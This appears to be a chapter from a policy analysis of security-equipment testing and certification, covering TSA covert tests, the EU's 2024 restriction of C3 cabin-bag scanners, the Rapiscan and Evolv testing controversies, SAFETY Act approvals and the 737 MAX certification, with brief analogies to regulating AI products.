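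The figure comes from press reports. DHS OIG's unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), says that the office examined body scanners, their software and screeners' performance, but that the number of tests and the results are secret.

Roth told Congress that his office ran its tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and got similar results at all of them. He said the testers were ordinary auditors with no special knowledge or training. Press accounts instead describe Red Teams at dozens of airports, so the 67 failures may not come from exactly the tests Roth described. If they do, the result is more worrying, because a terrorist would probably prepare more carefully than an auditor.

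Roth's office tested the whole checkpoint, so the 96% failure rate is not the rate at which the scanners missed threats. It found faults in the technology and the procedures as well as human error. Some layers of security were "simply missing", which weakens the argument that other layers will make up for a faulty machine. BGR's *TSA Security Checks Can Easily Be Fooled, Homeland Security Finds* describes a tester with a fake bomb taped to his back who set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down didn't find it. A more sensitive machine would not have helped, because this one had already raised the alarm.

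A product fails when it no longer meets its own standard, as some of the trace detectors did, but a system can fail even when every product in it passes. Suppose a scanner alarms on 95% of threats, but screeners find the hidden item after only 60% of those alarms. The checkpoint then stops 57% of threats, and laboratory tests of the scanner won't show why. Repairs or delisting may solve a product failure, while a system failure may call for better training or different procedures.

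A covert test alone often can't distinguish the two. The National Research Council panel had noticed this problem with trace detectors, which work only if the operator wipes the right part of a bag. It proposed separate tests of whether operators take good samples, whether the wipe picks up enough residue, and whether the machine then detects it. DHS did something similar after the 2015 covert tests. It set up a team to address the weaknesses they had exposed, and that work led to the laboratory tests of trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners.

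An AI filter could fail in the same way as a checkpoint. It might pass its certification test, but the company using it might set the alarm threshold too high, ignore alerts or let a flagged user keep trying. Covert tests of the finished service from ordinary accounts could reveal such failures.

Later covert tests found the same mix of faults. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reported weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. Separate tests on checked baggage found weaknesses in the same three areas, according to HSToday. The detailed results are secret, so the public cannot tell whether checkpoints have become better at stopping bombs since 2015.

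## Europe's suspension of its newest cabin-bag scanners, 2024 to 2026

When the American laboratory tested machines taken from airports, it found individual units that no longer met their standard. The European Union had a broader problem in April 2024, when it concluded that one approved configuration of a cabin-bag scanner did not screen liquids well enough at any airport that used it. Within five months it had restricted every scanner of the newest type.

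### Who tests and who approves

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) is an organisation of European governments, including some outside the EU. It runs the Common Evaluation Process, in which national test centres check security equipment against shared European standards. The centres follow written Common Testing Methodologies, so in principle a scanner should get the same result at any centre. The main participants are France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. TSA joined as an associate in June 2025.

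According to ECAC, a pass in this process is neither an approval nor a certification, and each country remains responsible for approving what its airports use. The European Commission grants an approval called the "EU Stamp", which allows airports throughout the EU to install a machine. Since January 2020, equipment that passes ECAC's evaluation has automatically been eligible for the Stamp. The Commission therefore relies on a testing process in which it is only an observer.

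Cabin-bag scanners can meet one of three standards. At a C1 scanner, passengers must take electronics and liquids out of their bags. Electronics can stay in at a C2 scanner, and liquids can too at a C3 scanner, so a C3 machine has to distinguish a bottle of shampoo from liquid explosive without anyone opening the bag.

### One machine, one algorithm, named trays

ECAC (2026) publishes the results as a list, and the edition of 6 July 2026 runs to 32 pages. Each entry gives the hardware, the version of the detection algorithm, the trays that carry the bags and the operating instructions. A few entries show how specific this is:

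| Scanner | Algorithm | Standard | Makers of the listed trays | First notified | Largest liquid container |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogic ConneCT | 9.15.01 | C2 | Herbert, Vanderlande, MacDonald Humfrey | March 2019 | Liquids come out of the bag |
| Analogic ConneCT | 9.17.01 | C3 | Vanderlande | March 2019 | 100 ml |
| Analogic ConneCT | 9.17.02 | C3 | Herbert, MacDonald Humfrey | March 2019 | 100 ml |
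| Smiths HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX | 20-50-00 | C3 | Cassioli, OneTray, Smiths | February 2021 | 100 ml |
| Smiths HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX | 20-71-00 | C3 | Cassioli, OneTray, Smiths | July 2025 | 2 litres |

The same Analogic scanner meets C2 with one algorithm and C3 with another. Its C3 software comes in different versions for different trays, presumably because the tray goes through the X-rays with the bag and the software has to allow for it. If an airport bought a cheaper tray, the approval might no longer cover its scanner, even though the scanner was unchanged.

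ECAC publishes the software versions it has evaluated, whereas TSA omits them from the public edition of its cargo list. Anyone who knows which version an airport is running can therefore check whether ECAC has evaluated it. But the manufacturer supplies the configuration details, so an entry is accurate only if the manufacturer reported them correctly.

Some entries look like one product under two names. Rapiscan's 920CT has the same algorithm numbers as Analogic's ConneCT and works with the same trays. Counting entries would therefore overstate how many independent designs had passed. A list of AI products would have this problem on a larger scale, since many companies sell services built on the same few AI models.

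ECAC marks an entry "CC" when the committee in charge of the process has accepted that a change to the configuration doesn't affect detection. Every CC mark dated 6 July 2026 is on an entry that includes a tray formerly made by Scarabee and now by Daifuku, so the committee seems to have approved little more than a change in the supplier's name. The American panel of 1998 would have let manufacturers make such changes without asking permission. New detection software generally gets its own entry and test result.

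This level of control is manageable because the software changes slowly. The list has new C3 software versions for the Smiths scanner in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2025. An AI developer can release that many in a few months.

A European approval can also expire when nothing is wrong with the machine. ECAC keeps separate lists of explosives detection systems, liquid detectors and body scanners that meet only an expired standard. EU countries may not use this equipment, and ECAC advises its other members against using it. The rule is stricter than TSA's practice of keeping older machines in service, and it forces airports to replace or upgrade equipment by a date they don't set.

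### From one scanner to all of them

On 23 April 2024 the European Commission suspended the EU Stamp of one scanner configuration, the Smiths HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX with algorithm 20-50-00. ECAC had listed that software more than three years earlier. According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024), technical information showed that the configuration "does not meet the required performance" on liquids in bags. Airports could keep using it, but only for containers of up to 330 ml.

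EU rules let the Commission suspend a Stamp without notice if it learns that equipment does not meet its standard. At the time, a suspension also barred airports from installing more of the machines.

ECAC and the Commission approve each configuration separately, so the suspension didn't apply to other manufacturers' C3 scanners, or even to older C3 software for the same Smiths machine. In principle, an airport could have avoided the 330 ml limit by going back to an earlier version of the software.

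Britain, which had left the EU but still belonged to ECAC, went further: with less than two days' notice, its Department for Transport limited liquids to 100 ml at every airport from 9 June 2024. Ian Taylor of the trade magazine Travel Weekly reported that only six airports, handling 6% of the country's passengers, had by then installed the new scanners throughout. One was London City, which used Leidos scanners, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The British limit therefore applied to scanners from at least one manufacturer that the Commission had not yet restricted.

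The department didn't explain its decision. Taylor guessed that it had received the same information as the Commission, and had chosen 100 ml because that was already the limit at airports with older scanners and two different limits would have confused passengers.

On 29 July, the European Commission followed with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024), which allowed any C3 scanner that had received its Stamp before 1 August 2024 to screen only containers of up to 100 ml. The limit took effect on 1 September to give airports time to prepare.

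The July regulation gave weaker grounds than the April decision. In April the Commission said that one configuration failed to meet the standard. In July it said that the existing C3 configurations "need to be revised in order to improve their performance", and called the new limit precautionary. It never said that the other manufacturers' scanners had failed a test.

The regulation also allowed the Commission to lift the limit for a configuration once the manufacturer had revised it and had it retested under the ECAC process, and the Commission had received the reports. To speed things up, the Commission could also grant a Stamp to equipment that an EU country had approved through its own national procedure, if the country supplied evidence that the equipment met the standard.

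### Getting back to two litres

Smiths waited almost a year. On 31 March 2025 ECAC's members agreed an "exceptional procedure" for C3 scanners and larger containers, under which they could accept results from tests done outside their normal process with an outside test method. This suggests that ECAC's own method wasn't ready to test large containers to everyone's satisfaction, although ECAC hasn't said so publicly.

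Britain approved the Smiths scanner first. The Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), its list of approved C3 machines, has included the scanner since 24 April 2025. In July, Britain sent ECAC test reports on behalf of itself, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. The reports covered a new algorithm, 20-71-00, with three types of tray.

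ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), a letter to Smiths dated 4 August, confirmed that these configurations met the C3 standard for containers of up to two litres. It replaced a letter of 25 July. ECAC's programme manager wrote of a "difficult period" and of lessons that would change the process, but did not say what the lessons were.

ECAC lists the same hardware and trays for the suspended and cleared configurations, so the fix appears to have been new software. An airport with the right Smiths scanner could therefore return to the two-litre limit once it had installed the update, without buying another machine.

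Easing the liquid rules took longer than the headlines implied. *Europe's airports prepare to ease unpopular liquid rules* (Connor, 2025) reported that by August 2025 airports in 21 EU countries were using or installing about 700 of these CT scanners. Munich had many of them but put off the software upgrade until after the summer holidays. Frankfurt had them in only 40 of its nearly 190 lanes, and kept the old rule for everyone because passengers couldn't know which lane they would get.

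Other manufacturers have waited much longer for clearance. In July 2026, 22 months after the limit took effect, ECAC listed 41 C3 configurations from seven manufacturers and marked 40 of them with an asterisk, meaning the 100 ml limit still applied. The only exception was the new Smiths software.

The asterisk on Leidos's ClearScan HS with algorithm 1.4.60 is puzzling. This version joined the list on 29 May 2026, but both ECAC's footnote and the regulation apply the limit only to equipment first notified before August 2024. The laboratories may have tested the new software only with small containers, or someone may have copied the asterisk from the older entries by mistake. The Smiths entry explicitly states a two-litre limit and the Leidos entry doesn't, so an airport would be unwise to treat the Leidos software as cleared.

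National authorities could have approved scanners before ECAC listed them. Britain first published its C3 list in February 2025, two months before adding Smiths, so it had presumably already approved at least one other machine, though perhaps only for small containers. Airports' announcements don't settle the question either. Zurich began accepting two-litre containers in late June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Zurich Airport eases rules on liquids in hand luggage* (2026). Shannon, in Ireland, did so on 7 September after upgrading scanners installed in 2021. Corry's *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* (2026) doesn't name the manufacturer.

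Liquid limits now vary by airport. Heathrow, which uses the Smiths scanner, accepts two litres, while *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026* (Baker) lists Luton and Manchester as still at 100 ml. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had CT scanners at all its departure and transfer checkpoints by summer 2021, earlier than any other major airport, but in August 2026 it still told passengers to keep to 100 ml.

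### Restricting the scanners instead of switching them off

The published fault concerned liquids, and the Commission let airports keep using the scanners as before for laptops and everything else. An outright ban would have made sense if the scanners had stopped detecting explosives in general. Airports that lost their C3 scanners would have had to bring back older X-ray machines or search more bags by hand, which might well have made security worse.

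A limit on bottle size is also easy to apply, because an officer can read the label and doesn't need to know how the algorithm works or where it fails. But the limit moves part of the job from the machine to the staff, who have to find and remove large bottles from bags that passengers may have packed under another airport's rules. The American covert tests showed how unreliable that kind of work can be.

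It is harder to judge whether 100 ml was the right limit. In April the Commission considered 330 ml safe enough for the one configuration it knew had failed. Three months later it set a much lower limit for every configuration, including those it had not reported as failing. The regulation doesn't explain the change. The Commission may have had new test results, or it may have wanted the same limit as at older checkpoints.

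The July regulation also relaxed the ban on new installations. The Commission can now let airports install more units of a suspended configuration, provided they take the same precautions as with the existing ones. This helped airports that were halfway through replacing their equipment. The change makes sense when a software update can repair the scanner, since the hardware will be in place when the update arrives. But manufacturers can keep selling a product with a known weakness, so they have less reason to fix it quickly.

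A regulator could similarly limit what an AI model may be used for until the developer fixes a fault. This would work best where the restriction is as clear as a limit on bottle size. A regulator could fairly easily check that a model has no access to laboratory equipment, but checking that it never gives dangerous advice about biology would be much harder.

### The airports' complaint

ACI EUROPE, the trade association for European airports, said its members would comply in full but that the early buyers had been badly treated. According to its *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024), a C3 scanner cost on average eight times as much as the conventional X-ray machine it replaced, and four times as much to operate and maintain. Airports had bought the scanners "in good faith" after the EU approved them without restriction, and passengers had now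 lost the main benefit. Airports would also need extra staff to deal with slower queues.

The complaint about money is fair, because the airports relied on an official list and bore the cost when it turned out to be wrong. TSA at least tells cargo companies that they buy provisionally approved scanners at their own risk. But EU rules allowed the Commission to suspend a Stamp without notice, so a Stamp did not guarantee permanent approval. A careful buyer could have tried to get the manufacturer to share the risk.

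British airports had a stronger case, because their government had ordered them to install the new scanners. ACI, the worldwide airport association, put the overall cost in Britain at more than 5 billion US dollars in *Strengthening aviation security equipment testing and certification processes*, its paper for the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

ACI EUROPE also objected that the EU had set no timetable and no process for lifting the limit. It was right about the timetable. The regulation did describe a process, but the procedure that cleared the Smiths scanner didn't exist until eight months later.

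When the EU cleared the scanner in July 2025, the association complained again, because Britain had cleared it three months earlier. ADS Advance's *ACI EUROPE welcomes lifting of LAGS restriction* (2025) quotes the association's director general, Olivier Jankovec, as saying that validating test results "takes forever". The dates in ECAC's letter don't quite support him, because Smiths didn't apply to ECAC until 25 June, two months after the British approval. ECAC received the test reports on 18 July and first announced its decision a week later. The public record doesn't show why Smiths applied when it did.

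His criticism of the system as a whole is more persuasive. He said that European testing depends on goodwill between countries and that nobody can guarantee they use the same methods. ACI EUROPE wants a single, properly funded EU system for testing and certification, led by the Commission and working closely with Britain and the United States. The worldwide association's paper adds that certifiers need to handle software upgrades faster, and suggests using qualified private laboratories.

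A single system would make it clear who is responsible for a delay, and it might avoid repeat tests of the same machine in several countries. But it wouldn't necessarily have caught the fault in 2021. If the test method had a gap, every laboratory using that method would have missed the fault, and putting them all under one authority would not change this. Some disagreement between countries may even be useful, because a second laboratory with a different method might notice what the first one missed.

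Airports also have an interest in quick approvals, because slow queues hurt them every day, while a missed bomb would mainly harm passengers and airlines.

### The case for precaution

The Commission gave only a short justification, but its reasoning is easy to infer. It knew that one approved configuration had failed on liquids, and it had information validated by ECAC's member states and laboratories that the other C3 configurations needed improvement. Retesting them all would take months at best, and in the meantime anyone could carry large bottles through the scanners. Potential attackers also knew roughly where to look for a weakness, because the April suspension had been public.

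Waiting, by contrast, meant longer queues and confiscated toiletries. Most airports had never lifted the 100 ml rule, so the restriction returned early adopters to the rule most others still applied. On these facts, the Commission seems to have been right to impose a limit quickly, even if some of the scanners later turned out to be fine.

The case weakens over time. A precaution is supposed to last until someone finds out whether the danger is real, and by July 2026 ECAC had published no such finding for six of the seven manufacturers. Their scanners may have failed new tests, or may not have been retested yet. An airport that owns one can't tell from the list whether to expect a software update next month or to start looking for another supplier.

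### What the public was never told

Neither the Commission nor ECAC has said publicly which liquids the Smiths software missed, or how often. This secrecy was easy to defend while airports still ran the old software.

Other gaps are harder to justify. The Commission wrote that it had "received" technical information, without saying whether it came from a laboratory, a government or the manufacturer. If routine retesting found the fault, the system was working, though slowly. If someone found it by chance, other equipment could have similar faults that nobody has looked for.

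The public also doesn't know whether the software was already inadequate when it passed in 2021 or whether regulators later required more of it. Airports' explanations didn't resolve this. Eindhoven Airport (2024) told passengers that the new limit was unrelated to any change in the threat level and that the airport was following Commission guidelines. A year later, ACI's paper called the cause "a temporary technical issue".

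The restriction of every manufacturer's scanners at once and the later use of an outside test method both suggest a weakness in the original tests, though a weakness shared by the scanners would explain the restriction equally well. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the lists, because a bad test casts doubt on every product that passed it, while a bad scanner can be fixed with an update. ECAC could say whether the tests or the scanners were at fault without revealing any explosives or detection rates.

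## Vendors accused of misleading testers and buyers: Rapiscan and Evolv

Two American vendors have faced accusations of misleading testers or buyers. A congressman suspected Rapiscan of rigging a test, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, accused Evolv of deceiving schools. The European Commission never publicly accused Smiths of misleading anyone about its scanner.

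### Rapiscan's body scanners

In 2012 Rapiscan was one of two companies that supplied body scanners to US airports. Its machines used weak X-rays to produce an image of the passenger's body under the clothes, and an officer in a separate room checked the image for hidden objects. After complaints about privacy, the government told both suppliers to add software that would detect suspicious objects itself and mark them on a generic outline instead of showing the passenger's body. L-3, the other supplier, managed this, but Rapiscan had trouble.

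On 13 November 2012 Representative Mike Rogers, chair of the House subcommittee on transportation security, wrote to the head of TSA about a tip his committee had received. He wrote that Rapiscan "may have attempted to defraud the government by knowingly manipulating an operational test", according to Skift's *TSA vendor accused of manipulating tests of body-imaging technology for airport scanners* (2012). Rapiscan denied ever falsifying test data.

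Rogers raised the matter at a hearing two days later. John Sanders, the TSA official in charge of security technology, would not say that TSA had "any evidence that documents that they absolutely did", according to a transcript quoted by EPIC (2012), a privacy group. *Maker of Airport Body Scanners Suspected of Falsifying Software Tests*, a press article reposted by Infowarrior, pointed out that it was also unclear how Rapiscan could have manipulated the tests, because an outside party had run them. The software failed in the end, so any manipulation didn't win approval.

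TSA had planned to move scanners to smaller airports, many of which had no space for a viewing room, according to ProPublica's *TSA X-Ray Body Scanners Sit Idle in Warehouse*. Without the new software, 91 machines worth $14 million went to a Texas warehouse instead, Rogers (2012) told the hearing.

In January 2013 TSA ended the contract because Rapiscan could not finish the software by the deadline. TSA had already removed 76 of the scanners, and Rapiscan agreed to pay for removing the other 174, according to AVweb's *TSA Makes Changes To Full Body Scanning*. DHS also proposed to debar Rapiscan, which would have shut it out of new federal contracts. They settled the same year with an administrative agreement that let Rapiscan keep bidding but required it to tighten its compliance procedures. Neither the missed deadline nor the settlement established that anyone had manipulated a test.

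The alleged method never became public, so it is hard to say what would have prevented it. The best general protection is probably for the tester to keep the raw scans and a copy of the exact software it tested, so that someone else can repeat the test if a tip comes in.

### A part that TSA had not approved

In December 2013 TSA cancelled a roughly $60 million order for Rapiscan's carry-on baggage scanners because the company had used a component that TSA had not approved. The earlier dispute was about test results, but this one was about an undeclared change to an approved product. The new part may have worked as well as the old one, but when an approval covers one exact configuration, the manufacturer can't decide that for itself.

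An inspector can catch a substitution by opening delivered machines and comparing them with the approved parts list. Opening one is enough if the manufacturer has changed every unit, but if it has changed one in ten, the inspector needs to open 29, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one changed unit.

Substitution would be easier to hide in an AI service, because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing anything the customer sees. An inspector would need a digital fingerprint of the approved files and a way to check that the company's servers were running them.

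### What Evolv's testers found

Evolv makes Evolv Express, a scanner that people walk through without emptying their pockets. Its software is supposed to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. According to the FTC, Evolv had Express scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states, and schools made up half of its business.

In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a venue in Columbus, Ohio. Its public report, published in March 2022, gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. A longer private version gave it 1.3 out of 3 for detecting knives. IPVM, a security-equipment research firm, obtained the private version through a freedom-of-information request and shared it with the BBC.

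Express missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. IPVM gives a detection rate of 53% for all knives, and 0% for some of them. No whole number of detections in 24 walkthroughs comes to 53%, so the two figures probably cover different sets of knives. If the 24 walkthroughs were independent, 14 detections would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 37% to 78%. The 0% rate for some knives matters more because an attacker can choose which knife to bring.

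Express also detected only 92% of micro-compact pistols. One evaluator noted that Express had caught all of them until the testers introduced "additional rigors", so its rate in the harder trials must have been below 92%. Another evaluator wrote that Express could not detect non-ferrous metals such as aluminium and lead.

NCS4 scored Express on eight items under ferrous metal detection but published only their average, 2.7, which hid the 1.3 for knives. The other seven items must have averaged about 2.9. Even a zero for knives would have lowered the published average only to about 2.5. The overall score of 2.84 hid the problem further, because working indicator lights and an icon for a lost tablet connection each counted as much as detecting knives.

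The testers didn't try Express with large harmless objects such as laptops and umbrellas, so schools could not learn from the report how often it would stop a pupil for carrying a laptop.

### How the published report took shape

Evolv paid for the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* cites a draft agreement that names Evolv as "sponsor", and two people familiar with such tests put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. The published report mentioned none of this, and an Evolv executive called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party".

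Evolv also drafted the list of test criteria and sent NCS4 the final version the day before the trial. An NCS4 director had earlier told Evolv that the list was "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding features that the company liked to show in sales demonstrations.

The results still disappointed Evolv. Over the next few months it worked with NCS4 on at least 14 drafts, and the public version was less than half as long as the original. In a draft dated 19 January 2022, an Evolv employee deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected", according to BBC News. The employee also deleted the 1.3 score. In February an Evolv vice-president changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar objects will cause false alarms.

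NCS4 said that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, that it had kept control of the report, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said it had never asked for a score to be changed. But IPVM quotes an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm. NCS4 refused, but it did remove another score that Evolv had called low, saying that the evaluators had not observed that feature well enough to rate it.

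Evolv didn't dispute the private report's conclusions. It defended the secrecy by saying the details would give attackers a "blueprint". This is a fair reason not to name the knives that got through, and BBC News didn't name them either. But NCS4 could have published the 1.3 without naming any knives, and the evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

Security professionals could get the full report through Evolv's *NCS4 Report Full Version Request Access* page if they signed a non-disclosure agreement and Evolv approved the request. Evolv therefore decided which buyers saw the bad results. The television station WCNC reported that the school district in Columbus, where the test took place, bought scanners without being given the report.

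As a safeguard, the tester rather than the vendor would decide before the trial what to measure and which results to publish, and would then publish a result for each type of weapon, however bad. The vendor could correct factual errors in a separate reply. It could also pay for the test, as makers of trace detectors did under TSA, provided the report disclosed this and the payment didn't depend on the result.

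An AI developer that hires an outside tester could control publication in the same way, and readers of a favourable summary would not know what it left out.

### The FTC case

Evolv advertised far better detection than the testers had found. Its chief executive said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", and the company promised "weapons-free zones". After the NCS4 report came out, he told investors the results were "very positive".

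In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that Express had reportedly missed. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity. At the higher setting, it had what the FTC called "a 50% false alarm rate", which could mean either that half of its alarms were false or that half of the people it scanned set off false alarms. The district later replaced the scanners with metal detectors.

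The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, after a 5–0 vote. It alleged that Evolv had misrepresented how well Express detected weapons and ignored harmless items, and had claimed without support that Express was faster, more accurate and cheaper to staff than a metal detector. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the FTC said in its complaint that Evolv's insistence that Express was not a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal objects.

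Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. According to PYMNTS's *FTC*, Evolv said the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. That is partly right, because the case was about advertising. But one of the disputed claims was that Express would detect all weapons, and the private test results contradict that claim.

A judge signed the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The NCS4 test would probably not be enough, since NCS4 told IPVM that its reports are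 not "a validation of capabilities".

The order imposed no fine, but it let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or installed extra scanners more than 45 days after the first, presumably because those buyers had a better idea of what they were getting.

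The remedy came more than two and a half years after the misleading report. A qualified products list would have required the evidence before the sale, but schools and stadiums don't have to buy from one.

### What SAFETY Act approval means

Evolv had an official approval under the SAFETY Act of 2002. Congress passed the Act so that fear of lawsuits would not keep companies from selling anti-terrorism products. The Act offers two main levels of liability protection, which DHS's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) set out in detail.

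The lower level, Designation, applies only to lawsuits that arise from an act of terrorism. It caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. It would probably not help Evolv in a lawsuit over a school stabbing that wasn't terrorism.

The higher level, Certification, adds a presumption that the seller is immune from such claims. A victim can overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller deliberately deceived DHS in its application. DHS puts certified products on its Approved Products List for Homeland Security. Products still in trials can receive a temporary form of Designation, which normally lasts no more than 36 months.

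Despite its name, the Approved Products List is quite different from TSA's lists. To certify a product, DHS reviews its design and decides whether it will perform as intended, is safe, and conforms to the seller's specifications, whereas TSA writes the detection standard itself. DHS may run its own studies but doesn't have to, and can rely on the seller's data. DHS's *Certifications* page lists baggage scanners alongside a baseball stadium's security programme, which no laboratory could test the way it tests a scanner.

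For Designation, DHS weighs a list of factors, including effectiveness and how likely the product would be to go unsold without protection. A product needn't satisfy all of them. Under the regulations, a Designation does not determine whether a product meets a buyer's requirements.

Both approvals run for a fixed term, five to eight years for Designation. Expiry affects only new sales, so a scanner sold during the term stays protected indefinitely, even if it is obsolete. The seller must report a change only if it takes the product outside the description in its approval. If DHS doesn't act on the report within 60 days, the change counts as approved. An AI filter with a similar approval could go through dozens of updates without a retest, as long as it still matched its description.

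DHS's *Approved Technologies* page lists Express as approved on 29 March 2022, with an expiry date of 31 March 2027. The page combines both levels without saying which one Express has, but Evolv announced a Designation at the time, and Evolv (2026) still described the approval as a Designation in June 2026. Express therefore appears never to have been certified or to have joined the Approved Products List. DHS also describes Express more modestly than Evolv's advertising does, calling it a "non-conventional Walk-Through Metal Detector" for finding "metal-based weapons" and giving no detection rate.

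Evolv nevertheless used the Designation as evidence of performance. In its 2022 announcement, the company said that designated products had gone through "rigorous use and review" to meet or exceed DHS's performance standards. Its chief executive told investors that the Designation and the NCS4 results were "further validation" of the technology. According to 21st Century Chronicle, Evolv later cited the Designation as an example of third-party testing, then corrected the claim because DHS had evaluated existing evidence without running a new test.

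In Britain, Evolv told BBC News that a government security body had tested its system, and the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny it. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reported that Evolv later withdrew the claim. When a government won't confirm whether it tested a product, buyers can't check a vendor's claim that the product passed.

A better public register would have exposed both claims. It would list each product's level of approval, who tested it and against what standard, and it would mark untested products as such. DHS could publish this without revealing detection rates. It could also withdraw approval from a seller that misdescribes its approval, as federal agencies can already do with products on their own qualified lists.

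## Aircraft approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Department of Homeland Security can certify an anti-terrorism product largely on the seller's data. Aviation regulators also rely on the manufacturer's data, but they ask for far more, mostly about how engineers designed and built the aircraft.

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design. The factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals. The manufacturer and the regulator begin by agreeing on the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. It consists mostly of published airworthiness standards, but also includes any exemptions from them and special conditions for features they didn't anticipate. The manufacturer and the regulator also agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory tests or test flights. Gathering the evidence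 takes years. Boeing applied for approval of the first 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

### Why regulators look inside the aircraft

Under US guidance, a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by flying, because it would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft some 340,000 years of non-stop flight.

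Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the design. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. A system that relies on one of them will get bad data once in 100,000 hours.

This method works for parts that wear out, but a mistake in software is there from the first flight and has no meaningful failure rate, so regulators look at how the developers worked. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a number of objectives that developers must show they have met.

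| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program pushes the nose down if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the nose is too high. One test, with all three conditions true, runs every statement and satisfies level C. Level B also needs a test in which the program does not push the nose down. Level A needs at least four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three in which only one condition is false, a different one each time.

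Developers must also link what the software does to written requirements and test each requirement, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. At the higher levels, they must trace the requirements to the code.

The laboratory that tests airport scanners doesn't examine how their software reaches a decision, and doesn't need to. Examining the software's inner workings gives a regulator some evidence about failures too rare to appear in any test. It also helps with updates, because the records show which requirements and tests a changed line of code affects. But software can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if a requirement is wrong.

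### A new aircraft on an old certificate

The FAA first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved the MAX, the plane's fourth generation, by amending the existing type certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how this approval process worked.

Under the FAA's "changed product rule", the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts they affect, must normally meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. The manufacturer can use an older standard if the change is not significant, if it doesn't affect the part in question, or if the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. The MAX therefore had to meet a mix of standards dating from 1967 to 2012, plus a few later ones that Boeing chose to adopt.

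The rule makes sense because manufacturers would make fewer improvements if each one meant bringing the whole aircraft up to the latest standards. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems interact, or how pilots cope with them. Some members wanted the FAA to evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft and set criteria for deciding when an old design needs a new certificate.

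The National Research Council panel had given a similar warning about small changes to scanners. AI developers, too, often present a new model as the next version of an old one. If a regulator reviewed only what changed in each version, it could eventually approve a model that was very different from the original and that nobody had assessed as a whole.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

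The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which makes the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make. It acted only when the aircraft was pulling unusually high g-forces and had a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

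Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the requirement that g-forces be high, because they are not high in slow flight. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, although the aircraft had two.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review called the original version of MCAS "relatively benign" and the later one "much more aggressive". It found that Boeing didn't consistently update its safety assessments as the system changed, and that nobody identified how much extra work the new version might create for pilots. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it sent to the FAA, which were so long and fragmented that the review team found it hard to judge whether the system complied.

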